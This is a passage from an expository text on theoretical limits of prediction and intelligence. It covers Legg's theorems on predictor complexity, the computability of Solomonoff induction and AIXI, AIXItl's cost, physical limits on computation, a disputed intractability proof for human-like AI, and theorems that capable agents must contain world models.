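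Legg's thesis gives a less trivial example, a short program that looks for repetition. It tries to divide the data into an opening passage and a recurring block, beginning with the shortest possibilities, and predicts that the block will continue. Given 11010, it first tries an opening 1 followed by repeated 1s, which doesn't fit. An opening 1 followed by repeated 10s does fit, so it predicts 1. The same program can learn a sequence that repeats a block of a million random bits forever. Such a sequence takes about a million bits to describe, wherever one starts reading, but the program can predict it once the block has repeated.

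Could some short predictor learn *every* sequence up to a high complexity? Legg proved that none can. If a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity n or less, then

$$K(p) \ge n - c$$

where c is a constant that depends on the reference machine but not on n or p. The proof uses the opposite sequence again. To print it, one needs only the predictor's own program and a few lines that run it and flip each guess. The sequence is therefore at most c bits more complex than the predictor. But the predictor fails on this sequence and learns everything up to n bits, so the sequence's complexity must be above n. If the extra lines take 50 bits, a predictor that learns every sequence up to 1,000 bits must itself have a complexity of at least 950 bits.

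A predictor of roughly this size exists. Some programs with n bits or fewer print forever, while others stop or get stuck. The predictor has the number that print forever, h, built into it. To guess the next bit, it runs all these programs side by side, waits until h of them have printed enough bits, and uses the next bit from one whose output matches the data so far.

Suppose there are only three programs. One prints 0000..., another prints 0101..., and the last prints 01 and then runs forever without printing more. Here h is 2. From the third bit onwards, the predictor can stop waiting as soon as two programs have printed enough. Without h, it could not determine whether the last program was stuck or slow. For an n of 1,000, writing down h takes about 1,021 bits, and the rest of the predictor adds only a constant.

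No short program can calculate h from n, since that would make the whole predictor short and contradict the theorem. Legg also proved that for every n there is a single sequence, of complexity about n, that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. To construct it, a large predictor tracks the errors of every predictor shorter than n bits and copies whichever has made the fewest. Each bit of the sequence is the opposite of what the large predictor predicts, so the error counts of all the shorter predictors grow without end, as they did for the rules "repeat" and "switch" on 10011001... To learn such a sequence, a predictor needs some information that it cannot get from the sequence itself, however many bits it reads.

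### What no one can prove

Complex programs are hard to analyse, and Legg found a limit on what can be proved about them. For any formal system (a set of axioms and rules of proof) that can express the claim "this program learns every sequence up to n bits", there is a threshold m. When n is above m, the system cannot prove the claim for any program, although the claim is true of infinitely many.

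The argument follows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that a formal system of this kind leaves some true statements unproved. It uses a program that goes through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that some predictor learns every sequence up to n bits, then prints that predictor and stops. Suppose the axioms, the rules and the search procedure take 1,000 bits, and n is a million, which takes only about 30 more bits to specify. If the search succeeded, a program of about 1,030 bits would produce a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a million bits. But any such predictor has a complexity of about a million bits, so the search cannot succeed. Legg assumes only that the system is consistent, but his argument needs the slightly stronger assumption that the system proves nothing false about predictors.

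He estimates that m would be on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and reference machine. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, less than two lines of this text, so the limit applies to programs of ordinary size.

The theorem does not fully support Legg's conclusion that mathematics cannot discover very powerful predictors and that their development must at some point become mainly experimental. For an n of 2,000, h is a whole number below 2^2001. We could in principle write one program for each possible value of h, and one of these programs would certainly learn every sequence up to 2,000 bits. If 2,000 is above the threshold, we cannot prove which one it is. The theorem also concerns only one kind of guarantee. Other strong guarantees can still be proved, even for short predictors, and Legg proves one of them himself.

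### How costly the hard sequences are

The sequence 101010... is easy to print, but it defeats only some predictors. A sequence that defeats *all* short predictors must be extremely slow to compute. To prove this, Legg describes a short predictor that, after seeing n bits, runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. It discards the programs whose output does not match the data and uses the first remaining program, in a fixed order, to predict the next bit. If some program prints the sequence and, from some point on, always reaches the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps, this predictor learns the sequence.

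This time limit is generous. For the hundredth bit it allows about 10^30 steps, which would take 40,000 years on a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second. Replacing 2^n with 2^(2^n) would allow more than 10^300 steps for the tenth bit and hardly lengthen the predictor's program. The time needed to compute a sequence that no short predictor can learn has to exceed such limits again and again. Legg calls these sequences "practically impossible to compute".

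No short program can learn every sequence that has a moderately short description, but one short program can learn every sequence that anybody could feasibly compute. That may include everything a predictor would meet in practice, as far as it follows a fixed rule. The program needs plenty of data, since it cannot try a rule a billion bits long until it has seen a billion bits of the sequence. It is also far too slow to use. To predict the 101st bit, it runs about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each, or some 10^60 steps in all. Legg's theorem about program length therefore does not rule out a practical master algorithm.

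### Which assumptions matter

Relaxing the standard of learning in these theorems makes little difference. The standard looks too strict, since a predictor that makes one error in every million bits forever counts as a failure. But a predictor gets *every* bit of its opposite sequence wrong, so it would also fail a much easier test, such as getting 60 per cent of its guesses right in the long run. The same proof shows that a predictor that passes this easier test on every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits must itself be at least about n bits long.

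These theorems depend on requiring a predictor to succeed on every sequence. Suppose we instead average its performance over all sequences, weighting them by simplicity, as Υ weights environments. If a predictor learns every sequence with complexity up to 1,000 bits, its opposite sequence has a weight below 2^(−1000), or about 10^(−301), so failing on that sequence barely lowers its average. It will fail on other sequences too, but none of these theorems prevents it from doing well on average.

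The opposite sequence also looks contrived, as though someone had read the predictor's code in order to make every guess wrong. The weather does not work against a predictor in this way, though a good rock-paper-scissors player tries to. To succeed every time, such an opponent would have to compute each of the predictor's guesses before replying, which is why a powerful predictor's opposite sequence takes so much computation to generate. But the proof does not require any opponent to exist, because the sequence is computable whether or not anyone generates it.

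The theorem about length applies to everything a predictor contains when it starts on a sequence, including what it has learned elsewhere. A short learning program that has already been trained on a lot of data may therefore count as a very complex predictor. So the theorem does not rule out producing a powerful predictor from a short training program and a lot of data, as the developers of large neural networks do. Complexity alone is not enough, since adding a million random bits to a predictor makes it more complex without improving its predictions.

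Legg extends his results to agents, because an agent must predict, explicitly or implicitly, which actions will bring reward. This holds for an agent that must succeed in every environment, since some environments simply reward correct predictions. In a particular environment, an agent may need few predictions, like a pinball player who keeps aiming at the ramp.

Changing the assumptions more radically does not produce the theory Legg was looking for. Giving predictors powers no program has would make them even less realistic, while limiting their time or memory would add new limits to the existing ones. Limiting the time to generate each bit makes the problem trivial, because the short predictor with the time limit then learns everything. Limiting the generator's memory has the same effect. Legg suggests restricting both the sequences and the predictors, and considering how fast a predictor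 learns, but he expects this to be much harder to analyse.

### Degrees of uncomputability

Solomonoff induction and AIXI avoid these limits because they are not programs, but a program can approximate some uncomputable quantities. The universal prior is one of the easier ones. A program can estimate the prior probability of a string x by running all programs side by side and adding 2^(−ℓ) whenever a program of length ℓ prints x. If a 3-bit program prints x after a second and a 5-bit program prints it after an hour, the estimate rises from 0.125 to 0.156. The estimate never falls and it approaches the true value, but nobody can tell how far it still has to rise.

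A prediction divides one such estimate by another, so it can rise or fall. If the estimate is 0.2 for the past data and 0.1 for the past data followed by a 1, the predicted probability of a 1 is 0.5. If the first estimate rises to 0.4, the prediction drops to 0.25, and if the second then rises to 0.3, the prediction rises to 0.75. The prediction eventually settles, and Leike and Hutter call such a quantity *limit computable*. Stopping the program at any time gives a provisional answer, which will be close to the correct one if the program has run for long enough, but we do not know how long that is. To approach anything beyond this level, a computer would need a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether a given program will ever stop.

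Excluding programs that print a few bits and then nothing more can make the universal prior harder to compute. These programs look like poor hypotheses about a sequence that never ends, but confirming that a program prints forever means confirming that it will always print another bit. Leike and Hutter proved that on some reference machines, the prior without these programs is not even limit computable. Solomonoff instead kept them and rescaled the probabilities of the next bit so that they sum to one. His version is limit computable and predicts just as well as the original.

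*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) turns the opposite sequence into an environment for AIXI. Suppose that a program could choose AIXI's actions. An environment could then run that program to check what the agent does, giving no reward as long as the agent acts as AIXI would and full reward forever once it does anything else. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, so the reward it expects falls towards zero. But this environment is computable and therefore has some weight in AIXI's prior, say 2^(−100), so deviating would always be worth at least that much. Once AIXI expects less than that, its best action is one that, by assumption, it does not take. This contradiction shows that no program can choose AIXI's actions. For any fixed lifetime, AIXI's choices would fit into a finite table, and some program contains that table, but no program can work out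 the table for every lifetime.

AIXI's exact choices are not even limit computable. Hutter had described a program whose guesses at AIXI's next action eventually settle on the right one, but this can fail if two actions are equally good. Suppose two buttons are each worth exactly 0.5. The program's estimates of both values approach 0.5, but which estimate is higher may keep changing, so its guess may never settle. Pressing either button would be optimal, but the program cannot determine that they are tied. Leike and Hutter therefore accept any policy whose expected reward is within a small margin ε of the best. For example, a program could keep its current guess unless another action's estimated value was more than 0.01 higher, and its guess would then settle.

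Leike and Hutter found a second obstacle to computability in the original definition of AIXI with an infinite lifetime. The definition mistakenly counts reward only in futures that never end. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 and the world then ends, while another gives a tiny reward, say 0.01, and the world continues without any further reward. An agent that maximises expected reward should take the first action, but the original definition selects the second. They replaced it with a definition that counts all reward received, whether or not the world continues. With this correction, a version of AIXI that comes within any chosen margin of the best is limit computable, and the margin can shrink towards zero over time.

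*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) collects these results and adds some for other agents, including BayesExp, the version of AIXI that explores in bursts.

| Agent | Exact version | Within a small margin |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent for a known computable environment | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI | Not limit computable | Limit computable |
| BayesExp | Not limit computable in general | Limit computable |

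If the agent knows its environment, a program can find a plan as close to optimal as required, given enough time. Most of AIXI's uncomputability therefore comes from using a universal prior to learn about an unknown environment.

Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent has to be at least limit computable, because otherwise nobody could approximate it in practice. That is a sensible minimum, but it guarantees little about real machines, which have to act at some point. A program that approximates Solomonoff induction for a billion steps and then gives its best guess is an ordinary predictor, so there is a sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts. If the program ran for more steps, there would still be such a sequence, though a different one.

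*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) objects that uncomputability seems to undermine Solomonoff's method as a foundation for artificial intelligence. Solomonoff had already answered this objection in 1997, saying that the method can still serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for other methods.

Nobody can calculate the universal prior exactly, but a program can approximate it from below, which is enough to show that a practical predictor falls short of the ideal, though not that it comes close. Suppose a predictor gave a long record of data a total probability of 2^(−800), and a search through programs has found that the universal prior gives it at least 2^(−500). The predictor has then done worse than the ideal by a factor of at least 2^300, so it has missed a pattern. If it had also given the data 2^(−500), it might still be far from ideal, because a program that is still running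 in the search might later print the same data and raise the lower bound.

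## Limits set by finite time, memory and energy

An agent can have all the information it needs and a finite procedure for using it, and still run out of time. Hutter gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose public key includes the product of two large primes. Anyone who knows the primes can decrypt the message quickly. The product determines them, just as 91 determines 7 and 13, so AIXI would need hardly any experience to read such messages. A real computer has to find the primes first. If the product has 600 digits, trying every divisor up to its square root could take 10^300 divisions.

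Hutter counts this separation of learning from computing among the key insights of his theory. It lets him ask how much experience an agent needs without considering its computing time. Including computing time adds further limits, which people often misread by assuming that a task requires as much time as one particular method takes. For example, trial division takes far longer to factor a large number than the fastest methods do.

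### What AIXItl guarantees, and at what price

Hutter wanted an agent that computes for t steps per cycle and is at least as intelligent as every other agent with the same time limit. This is close to what others call bounded optimality, which means being the best program that a given machine can run. He thought such an agent might not exist, and settled for one that needs a large multiple of t steps. That agent, AIXItl, runs every eligible program of up to l bits for up to t steps and takes the best action they suggest.

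The hard part is identifying the best suggestion, because no program can calculate the natural standard, expected reward under the universal prior. Hutter therefore requires each candidate program to output, along with its action, an estimate of the reward that will follow if that program keeps choosing the actions. A program could be selected every time by outputting a huge estimate, so AIXItl admits only programs with a mathematical proof that their estimates never exceed their expected reward.

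Before its first cycle, AIXItl checks every string of a chosen length to find the valid proofs of this kind. It keeps the programs of at most l bits that these proofs verify. In every cycle it runs all of these programs, sets the claimed value of any program that exceeds t steps to zero, and takes the action of the program with the highest claimed value.

Hutter proved that, in every cycle and after every possible history, AIXItl claims at least as much reward as any program within the limits on length, time and length of proof. AIXItl is optimal in this sense, but it may not earn the most reward. If program A claims a reward of 5 and would earn 6, while program B would earn 9 but can only justify a claim of 3 in the time available, AIXItl follows A.

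Hutter acknowledges that AIXItl is superior only to programs that can justify what they do. He doubts that a program beyond a certain complexity could choose good actions without some kind of justification, but concedes that this justification may not translate into a good estimate of reward. A program may also be honest but have no proof of its honesty, or only a very long one. The winning program can change from cycle to cycle, so each program has to continue what another started, which Hutter compares to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through.

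The time per cycle is of order t × 2^l. If l is 1,000 bits, 2^l is about 10^301. The one-off search for proofs takes even more steps, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program. If the proofs are 10,000 bits long, checking all the candidates takes about 10^3018 steps.

These figures measure the computation needed when the best program is not known in advance. If a single program won in every cycle, anyone who already had it could run it alone in t steps and get the same actions. Hutter's theorem therefore gives an upper limit on the computing time that this level of performance requires, but does not establish a minimum.

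The guarantee also means little if the agents used for comparison are weak. Hutter first considered a simpler agent that mixes all environment programs within the limits and plans exhaustively. In chess, this agent would be better than any player that searches by brute force in time t, but it would need 2^l times the computation. He dismisses it as useless in practice because a brute-force player with a reasonable amount of time plays very poorly.

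### What physics allows

Some limits on computing do not depend on the program or on the design of the machine. The physicist Rolf Landauer found one of them in 1961. Erasing a bit of information at temperature T releases heat of at least

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The laws of physics never merge two different states of the world into one, so the erased information has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of molecules.

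A step in a computation has a minimum energy requirement only if it loses information. The mathematician John von Neumann speculated in the 1950s that every logical operation had one, as Lloyd recounts in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), but he was wrong. Flipping a bit loses no information, because a second flip restores it. The operation AND turns two bits into one and does lose information, because three different pairs of inputs give the output 0. In 1973 the physicist Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done with reversible steps, which lose no information. Computing therefore has no minimum energy requirement in principle, although a real machine makes errors and must use energy to erase them.

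Energy also limits a computer's speed. A quantum system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Each logical operation involves such a change, so a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. For one kilogram of matter, E = mc² is about 9 × 10^16 joules, so the limit is 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second. Dividing the work among many processors doesn't raise this limit, because they share the same energy. If a thousand processors share it equally, each runs at a thousandth of the speed.

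Lloyd calls a one-litre machine at this limit the "ultimate laptop". It could hold about 2 × 10^31 bits, but only by turning all its matter into energy, so its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. It could make at most about one error in 10^10 operations if it were to remove its errors without overheating, and even then it would need 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the output of the Sun. It would also be of limited use for tasks whose steps must follow one another, because each bit could flip some 10^10 times while a signal crossed the machine at the speed of light. Lloyd estimates that ordinary matter storing a bit on each atomic nucleus would be slower, at 10^40 operations a second.

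Even the ultimate laptop could not run AIXItl usefully. With l set to 1,000 bits and only one step per program, it would need 2 × 10^250 seconds for one action. If it had to act once a second and gave each program a million steps, l could be at most 148 bits. A computer with the mass of the Earth would raise that limit to about 230 bits, or 29 bytes.

So no future hardware will find a useful program of ordinary size by trying them all, though other kinds of search may still find one. An Earth-sized computer at Lloyd's limit could perform about 4 × 10^92 operations in four billion years, enough to go through all strings of about 300 bits. Yet even a simple bacterium has a genome of more than a million bits. Natural selection produced such genomes without testing every one of that length, because partial successes survived and later variations built on them. The row of buttons with arrows was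 easier to search than the row of 1,024 unmarked buttons for the same reason, since every failed press also gave a hint.

### Checking every line of chess

Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on programming a computer to play chess also described how a perfect player would work in principle. Shannon estimated that one move by each side allows about 1,000 possibilities and that a typical game lasts 40 moves, which makes 1,000^40, or 10^120, lines of play. If the ultimate laptop checked one line per operation, it would need about 2 × 10^69 seconds, or 6 × 10^61 years, compared with the universe's age of about 10^10 years.

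A player can find a perfect move without checking every line, so the number of lines doesn't prove that perfect chess is physically impossible. Suppose White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each, which makes nine lines. White examines all three replies to the first move and finds that it guarantees at least a draw. Black's first reply to the second move wins for Black, so White can skip the other two replies because that move is already worse than the first. If Black's first reply to the third move also wins for Black, White has settled the matter after five lines.

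Computer scientists call this method alpha-beta pruning, and its savings multiply in a longer game. At best, when the search always tries the strongest moves first, it examines only about the square root of the total number of lines. That leaves 10^60 lines, which would take the ultimate laptop about 58 years. Pruning therefore cuts the running time by a factor of about 10^60 without reducing the quality of play.

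The search could finish in 58 years only if it guessed the best moves in advance and ran faster than Lloyd's rate for ordinary matter. At that rate, the same 10^60 lines would take about three trillion years. If the computer erased just one bit per line at room temperature, it would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in more than 200,000 years. A reversible computation could in principle avoid this energy use, but it would not shorten the search.

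Another method takes less time but more memory. Many sequences of moves lead to the same position, so a program could work out the value of each position once and store it in a table. Shannon estimated that there are roughly 10^43 possible chess positions. Judging by the number of operations alone, the ultimate laptop could work out all the values in less than a microsecond. But the table would take up at least 10^43 bits, about 500 billion times the laptop's memory.

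Winning at chess also takes far less than perfect play. Deep Blue beat Kasparov while examining around 200 million positions a second. A limit on operations prevents a machine from doing a task only if every method for the task exceeds that limit, which is very hard to prove. Nobody has proved even that factoring large numbers is hard for ordinary computers, and in 1994 Peter Shor found a fast method for quantum computers.

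### An attempted proof that human-like AI is intractable

Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to have a proof of this kind for human-like intelligence. They argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", so any AI systems people build in the near future are "at best decoys".

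In complexity theory, a problem is tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. When n is 300, a method that takes n³ steps needs 27 million, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^90. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. Most experts believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it, so proving that a problem is NP-hard shows that it is intractable only if they are right. The dispute over van Rooij's argument does not depend on this assumption.

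The argument grants an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, conditions better than any real engineer has. She can draw examples from a distribution 𝒟, each consisting of a situation and the behaviour of a human in it. Her task, "AI-by-Learning", is to find a program A of at most K bits that satisfies

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here B is the set of all behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours that are suitable in situation s, and n is the size of the situation. The program only has to beat random choice by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. If two out of ten behaviours are suitable in every situation, random choice succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and a program that succeeds 21 per cent of the time could be good enough. Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set the standard this low, and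 reason that if even meeting it is intractable, then building a real human-like AI must be too.

They then introduce a second problem, "Perfect-vs-Chance", and use a 2022 theorem by Shuichi Hirahara to show that it is intractable. The problem supplies strings of n bits, each labelled 0 or 1, with a promise that either some fast program of at most k bits gets every label right, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to determine which is true.

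Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could give it the labelled strings, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. A score of 60 per cent would rule out the second possibility, and a score of only 50 per cent would rule out the first, because the method would have found a better program if the first were true. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she has no such method.

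Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that the proof's error is to use 𝒟 in two senses. At first 𝒟 stands for human behaviour in human situations, but in the comparison with Perfect-vs-Chance it stands for any distribution that a fast program can sample from. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well but fail on the labelled strings. It would then not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there would be no contradiction.

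If Dr Ingenia's method must instead work for every such distribution, the proof can be valid, but it shows only that no fast method learns everything a fast program can do. Computer scientists have known this in broad terms since the 1980s, and the result is not specific to human intelligence.

Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out tasks that computers can already learn. Its mathematics does not depend on the examples coming from humans, so one can replace them with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The same steps then lead to the conclusion that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, although neural networks have learned to do it. They lead to the same conclusion about learning to tell dark images from bright ones, which requires only comparing average brightness with a threshold.

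Van Rooij and colleagues consider it important that they include only distributions that a fast program can sample from, which rules out many mathematically bizarre ones. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction still allows many behaviours that humans never show. For example, a fast program can generate behaviour with a cryptographic hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Human behaviour has far more structure, which a learner can exploit. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess.

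A class of problems can be hard even though some of its members are easy. Guerzhoy's example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. SAT is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Yet a fast method exists when each clause has only two variables. Van Rooij and colleagues have shown that the class contains hard distributions, but they would also need to show that human behaviour is one of them.

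The idealised conditions were meant to give a reliable lower bound on the task's difficulty, since whatever is intractable for Dr Ingenia should be at least as hard in the real world. This reasoning is sound if every idealisation makes the task easier. Free access to examples makes it easier, but having to cope with any distribution may make it harder, so the result is not a reliable lower bound for the real task.

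Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof, though he adds that he has not shown human-like AI to be tractable either. A more modest version of the theorem survives. As Neerlandistiek (2024) reports it from a talk by van Rooij, learning a model of human cognition from examples is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Much like the no free lunch theorems, this version shows that a successful learner has to rely on some assumptions. Van Rooij also proposed in the talk that researchers should treat computational models of the mind as theoretical tools instead of trying to build imitations of it, a proposal that does not depend on the theorem.

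### What a sound proof would need

A valid proof would first have to define "human-like" behaviour precisely enough to determine which distributions qualify. Guerzhoy points out that no one can derive a mathematical result about 𝒟 without a mathematical description of it. The proof would then have to show that learning is hard for those distributions in particular.

Some human behaviour may be unlearnable, because people can follow algorithms whose results are very hard to predict from examples. But people have little working memory and usually carry out long procedures on paper, and learning may be much easier if the examples include the written steps. Without those steps, the task may be hopeless for reasons that have little to do with the learner's intelligence, just as no one can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret, truly random key that is used only once. People may also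 carry out only a limited stock of known algorithms rather than arbitrary ones, and many of these already exist as computer code that a learner could study.

A sound proof would also have to account for inductive bias, a learner's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional neural networks, for instance, learn well from photographs partly because their design suits the structure of natural images. For any particular computable function, some learner has a suitable bias, so the proof would have to show that engineers cannot find such a bias in a reasonable time, not just that a learner without one would fail.

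Intractability also describes how the computation required grows with input size, without giving a figure for any particular size. A method that takes 2^(n/1000) steps is exponential, and therefore intractable by the usual definition, yet it needs only 1,024 steps when n is 10,000. Ruling out a machine that can handle situations of the size people face would require a lower bound on the number of steps at that size, which could then be compared with a ceiling such as Lloyd's.

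Children pose a problem for any proof of this kind, because they learn to behave like humans within about twenty years, using a brain that runs on some 20 watts. They start with biases that evolution supplied, and finding those biases may have taken most of the computation. Hutter speculates that evolution may have built into our genes something like the number Ω, whose first n binary digits determine whether each program of up to n bits ever stops. In that case, nobody could derive an efficient intelligent program from a simple definition such as AIXI. But the time needed to compute the first n digits of Ω grows faster than any computable function of n, and evolution was a physical process with limited time and energy, so it can hardly have computed many of them. Hutter adds that engineers could copy whatever evolution did find from our genes or the structure of our brains, though the theory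 would then be missing the important part.

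## What every capable agent must contain

One can also infer from an agent's success what it must contain, whatever its design. Most people who do this hope to prove that a capable agent needs a model of its world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks rejected that claim in 1991, arguing that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action without any internal model.

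### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, made the best-known attempt to prove the claim. In their set-up, a system is in some state, a regulator responds, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. The regulator is optimal if the entropy of the outcomes is as low as possible. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state in the same way.

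To prove this, suppose that in one state the regulator sometimes brings about outcome 1 and sometimes outcome 2. Shifting some probability to whichever outcome is more common overall would make the outcomes less evenly spread and so lower their entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one.

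Suppose the controller of the eight-position dial can see it and turn it by any amount. From position 5, three steps forward and five steps back both bring the dial to zero. A controller that chooses between them by tossing a coin is as successful as one that always turns forward. Conant and Ashby accept that the coin-tossing controller is optimal without being a model, and call it unnecessarily complex.

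Their slogan goes far beyond this result. They count a regulator as a model whenever its response is a function of the system's state, and that function can be constant. A controller with a button that returns the dial to zero from anywhere can press it every time and still count as a model of the dial, even though it would behave the same way however many positions the dial had. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, so it never has to infer that state. The slogan has nevertheless spread widely. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* puts the paper's citations at over 1,700, and Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* lists the slogan as a law.

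Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, changes the problem so that the regulator needs a model. The regulator receives information in two rounds. After the first round, it stores a note and loses everything else. The second round reveals which of several decisions it faces, and it must use the note to choose.

Suppose a barometer has four readings. The chance of rain is 80 per cent after either of the two lowest, 30 per cent after the third and 10 per cent after the highest. If the only possible decision is Hutter's choice between umbrella and sunglasses, which depends on whether the chance of rain is above 12.5 per cent, the note only has to separate the highest reading from the other three. But if the second round might instead offer an even bet on rain, which is worth taking only if the chance is above 50 per cent, the note must distinguish 80, 30 and 10 per cent. The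 shortest such note doesn't distinguish the two lowest readings, because no decision about rain depends on the difference.

Wentworth proves this in general. He assumes that whenever two readings imply different probabilities for the system's state, at least one possible decision calls for different choices. The shortest note that allows optimal choices then corresponds one to one with those probabilities. The note can use any code, but it records only what the evidence implies about the system. This fits the word "model" much better than a constant function does. However, the result requires a regulator that chooses perfectly and has no spare memory. A regulator with plenty of memory could store the raw reading and work out the chance of rain when needed.

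Others have extended the original theorem while keeping its definition of a model. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, for instance, covers outcomes that depend partly on chance.

### Agents with many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the agent can pursue a wide range of goals. It does not assume that the agent chooses perfectly or has limited memory.

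The environments have a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in. Each action in each state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, regardless of what happened earlier. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other through some sequence of actions. This last condition excludes irreversible choices like the one in Hutter's heaven-and-hell environment.

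The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step, or eventually. More complex goals string these together in a fixed order, and may join several sequences with "or". For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. A goal's depth, n, is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

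The agent now bases its actions on a goal as well as the history, and doesn't use chance. Richens and colleagues allow it to fall short of the best possible agent by a fraction δ, which they call its failure rate. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\pi \text{ succeeds})$$

If δ is 0.2 and the best possible robot would complete a repair 90 per cent of the time, this robot must complete it at least 72 per cent of the time. The condition restricts only the agent's performance, not how it works or how it learned.

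Richens and colleagues show how to use the choices of any such agent to calculate an approximate *world model*, by which they mean a set of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities.

### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

In a made-up case, a robot faces a door that sticks. A push opens it with probability 3/4, and the robot can always come back and push again. We don't know this probability and can't look inside the robot, but we can give it goals.

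Each goal offers two options. The robot can press a red button and then open the door *at most* k times in five pushes, or press a green button and then open it *more than* k times in five pushes. It has to make all five pushes either way, so its only decision is which button to press. The table gives the chance of success for each option.

| k | Red: at most k openings | Green: more than k openings | Better button |
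|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.999 | Green |
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.984 | Green |
| 2 | 0.104 | 0.896 | Green |
| 3 | 0.367 | 0.633 | Green |
| 4 | 0.763 | 0.237 | Red |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | Red |

An optimal robot switches from green to red at k = 4, the median number of openings in five pushes. Dividing 4 by 5 gives an estimate of 0.8 for a true probability of 0.75. The robot would switch at the same point for any probability between about 0.69 and 0.87, so goals with five pushes can't narrow the probability further. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at 75, which narrows the range to roughly 0.744 to 0.754.

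A less capable robot might switch at the wrong point, but δ limits how wrong it can be. With δ = 0.5, it may choose any option that is at least half as likely to succeed as the other. It may press red at k = 3, where red has a 0.367 chance of success and green has 0.633. But it can't press red at k = 2 or green at k = 4, so it must switch at 3 or 4. We then estimate the probability as 0.6 or 0.8.

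Repeating this for every state, action and next state yields the complete model. If P is a true transition probability and P̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Five pushes make a goal of depth 11, because the first button adds one step and each attempt adds two. The bound for an optimal robot at the door is then 0.19, and it falls to 0.043 with 100 pushes. A robot that succeeded only one per cent as often as the best possible one would also reveal the probability to within 0.043, provided it maintained that rate on goals about 20,000 steps deep. So a robot needs accurate knowledge of the probability even to perform poorly on very long goals.

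The agent can remain ignorant of rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error bound at 100 attempts is about 0.003, three times the probability. A robot could do well on all these goals and still treat a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible.

Agents that pursue only one-step goals don't need a model. Suppose a robot only ever has to light a lamp at the next step by pulling one of two levers. It needs to know which lever is more likely to work, but its choice is the same whether their chances are 90 and 80 per cent or 2 and 1 per cent. Richens and colleagues prove that an optimal agent's choices among one-step goals place no limit on any single transition probability. Those choices would also be optimal in a world where all actions have the same effects, and in that world the probabilities could be anything.

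### The experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the extraction method, which compares a run of successes with a run of failures. They used a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent learned from a record of random actions between 500 and 10,000 steps long, with ten agents trained for each length.

With goals up to depth 10, the extracted probabilities were off by an average of 0.171 for agents with 500 steps of experience and 0.066 for agents with 10,000. For the more experienced agents, the error fell to 0.032 at depth 100 but was still 0.031 at depth 600. The remaining error probably reflects what the agents had not learned. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the method still recovered fairly accurate models from agents that did well on average.

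However, every agent in the experiment had an explicit model and used it to plan. The experiment therefore shows that one can recover an agent's model from outside if the agent has one. It did not test the kind of agent Brooks had in mind, so the argument about those agents depends on the theorem alone.

### Weaker assumptions

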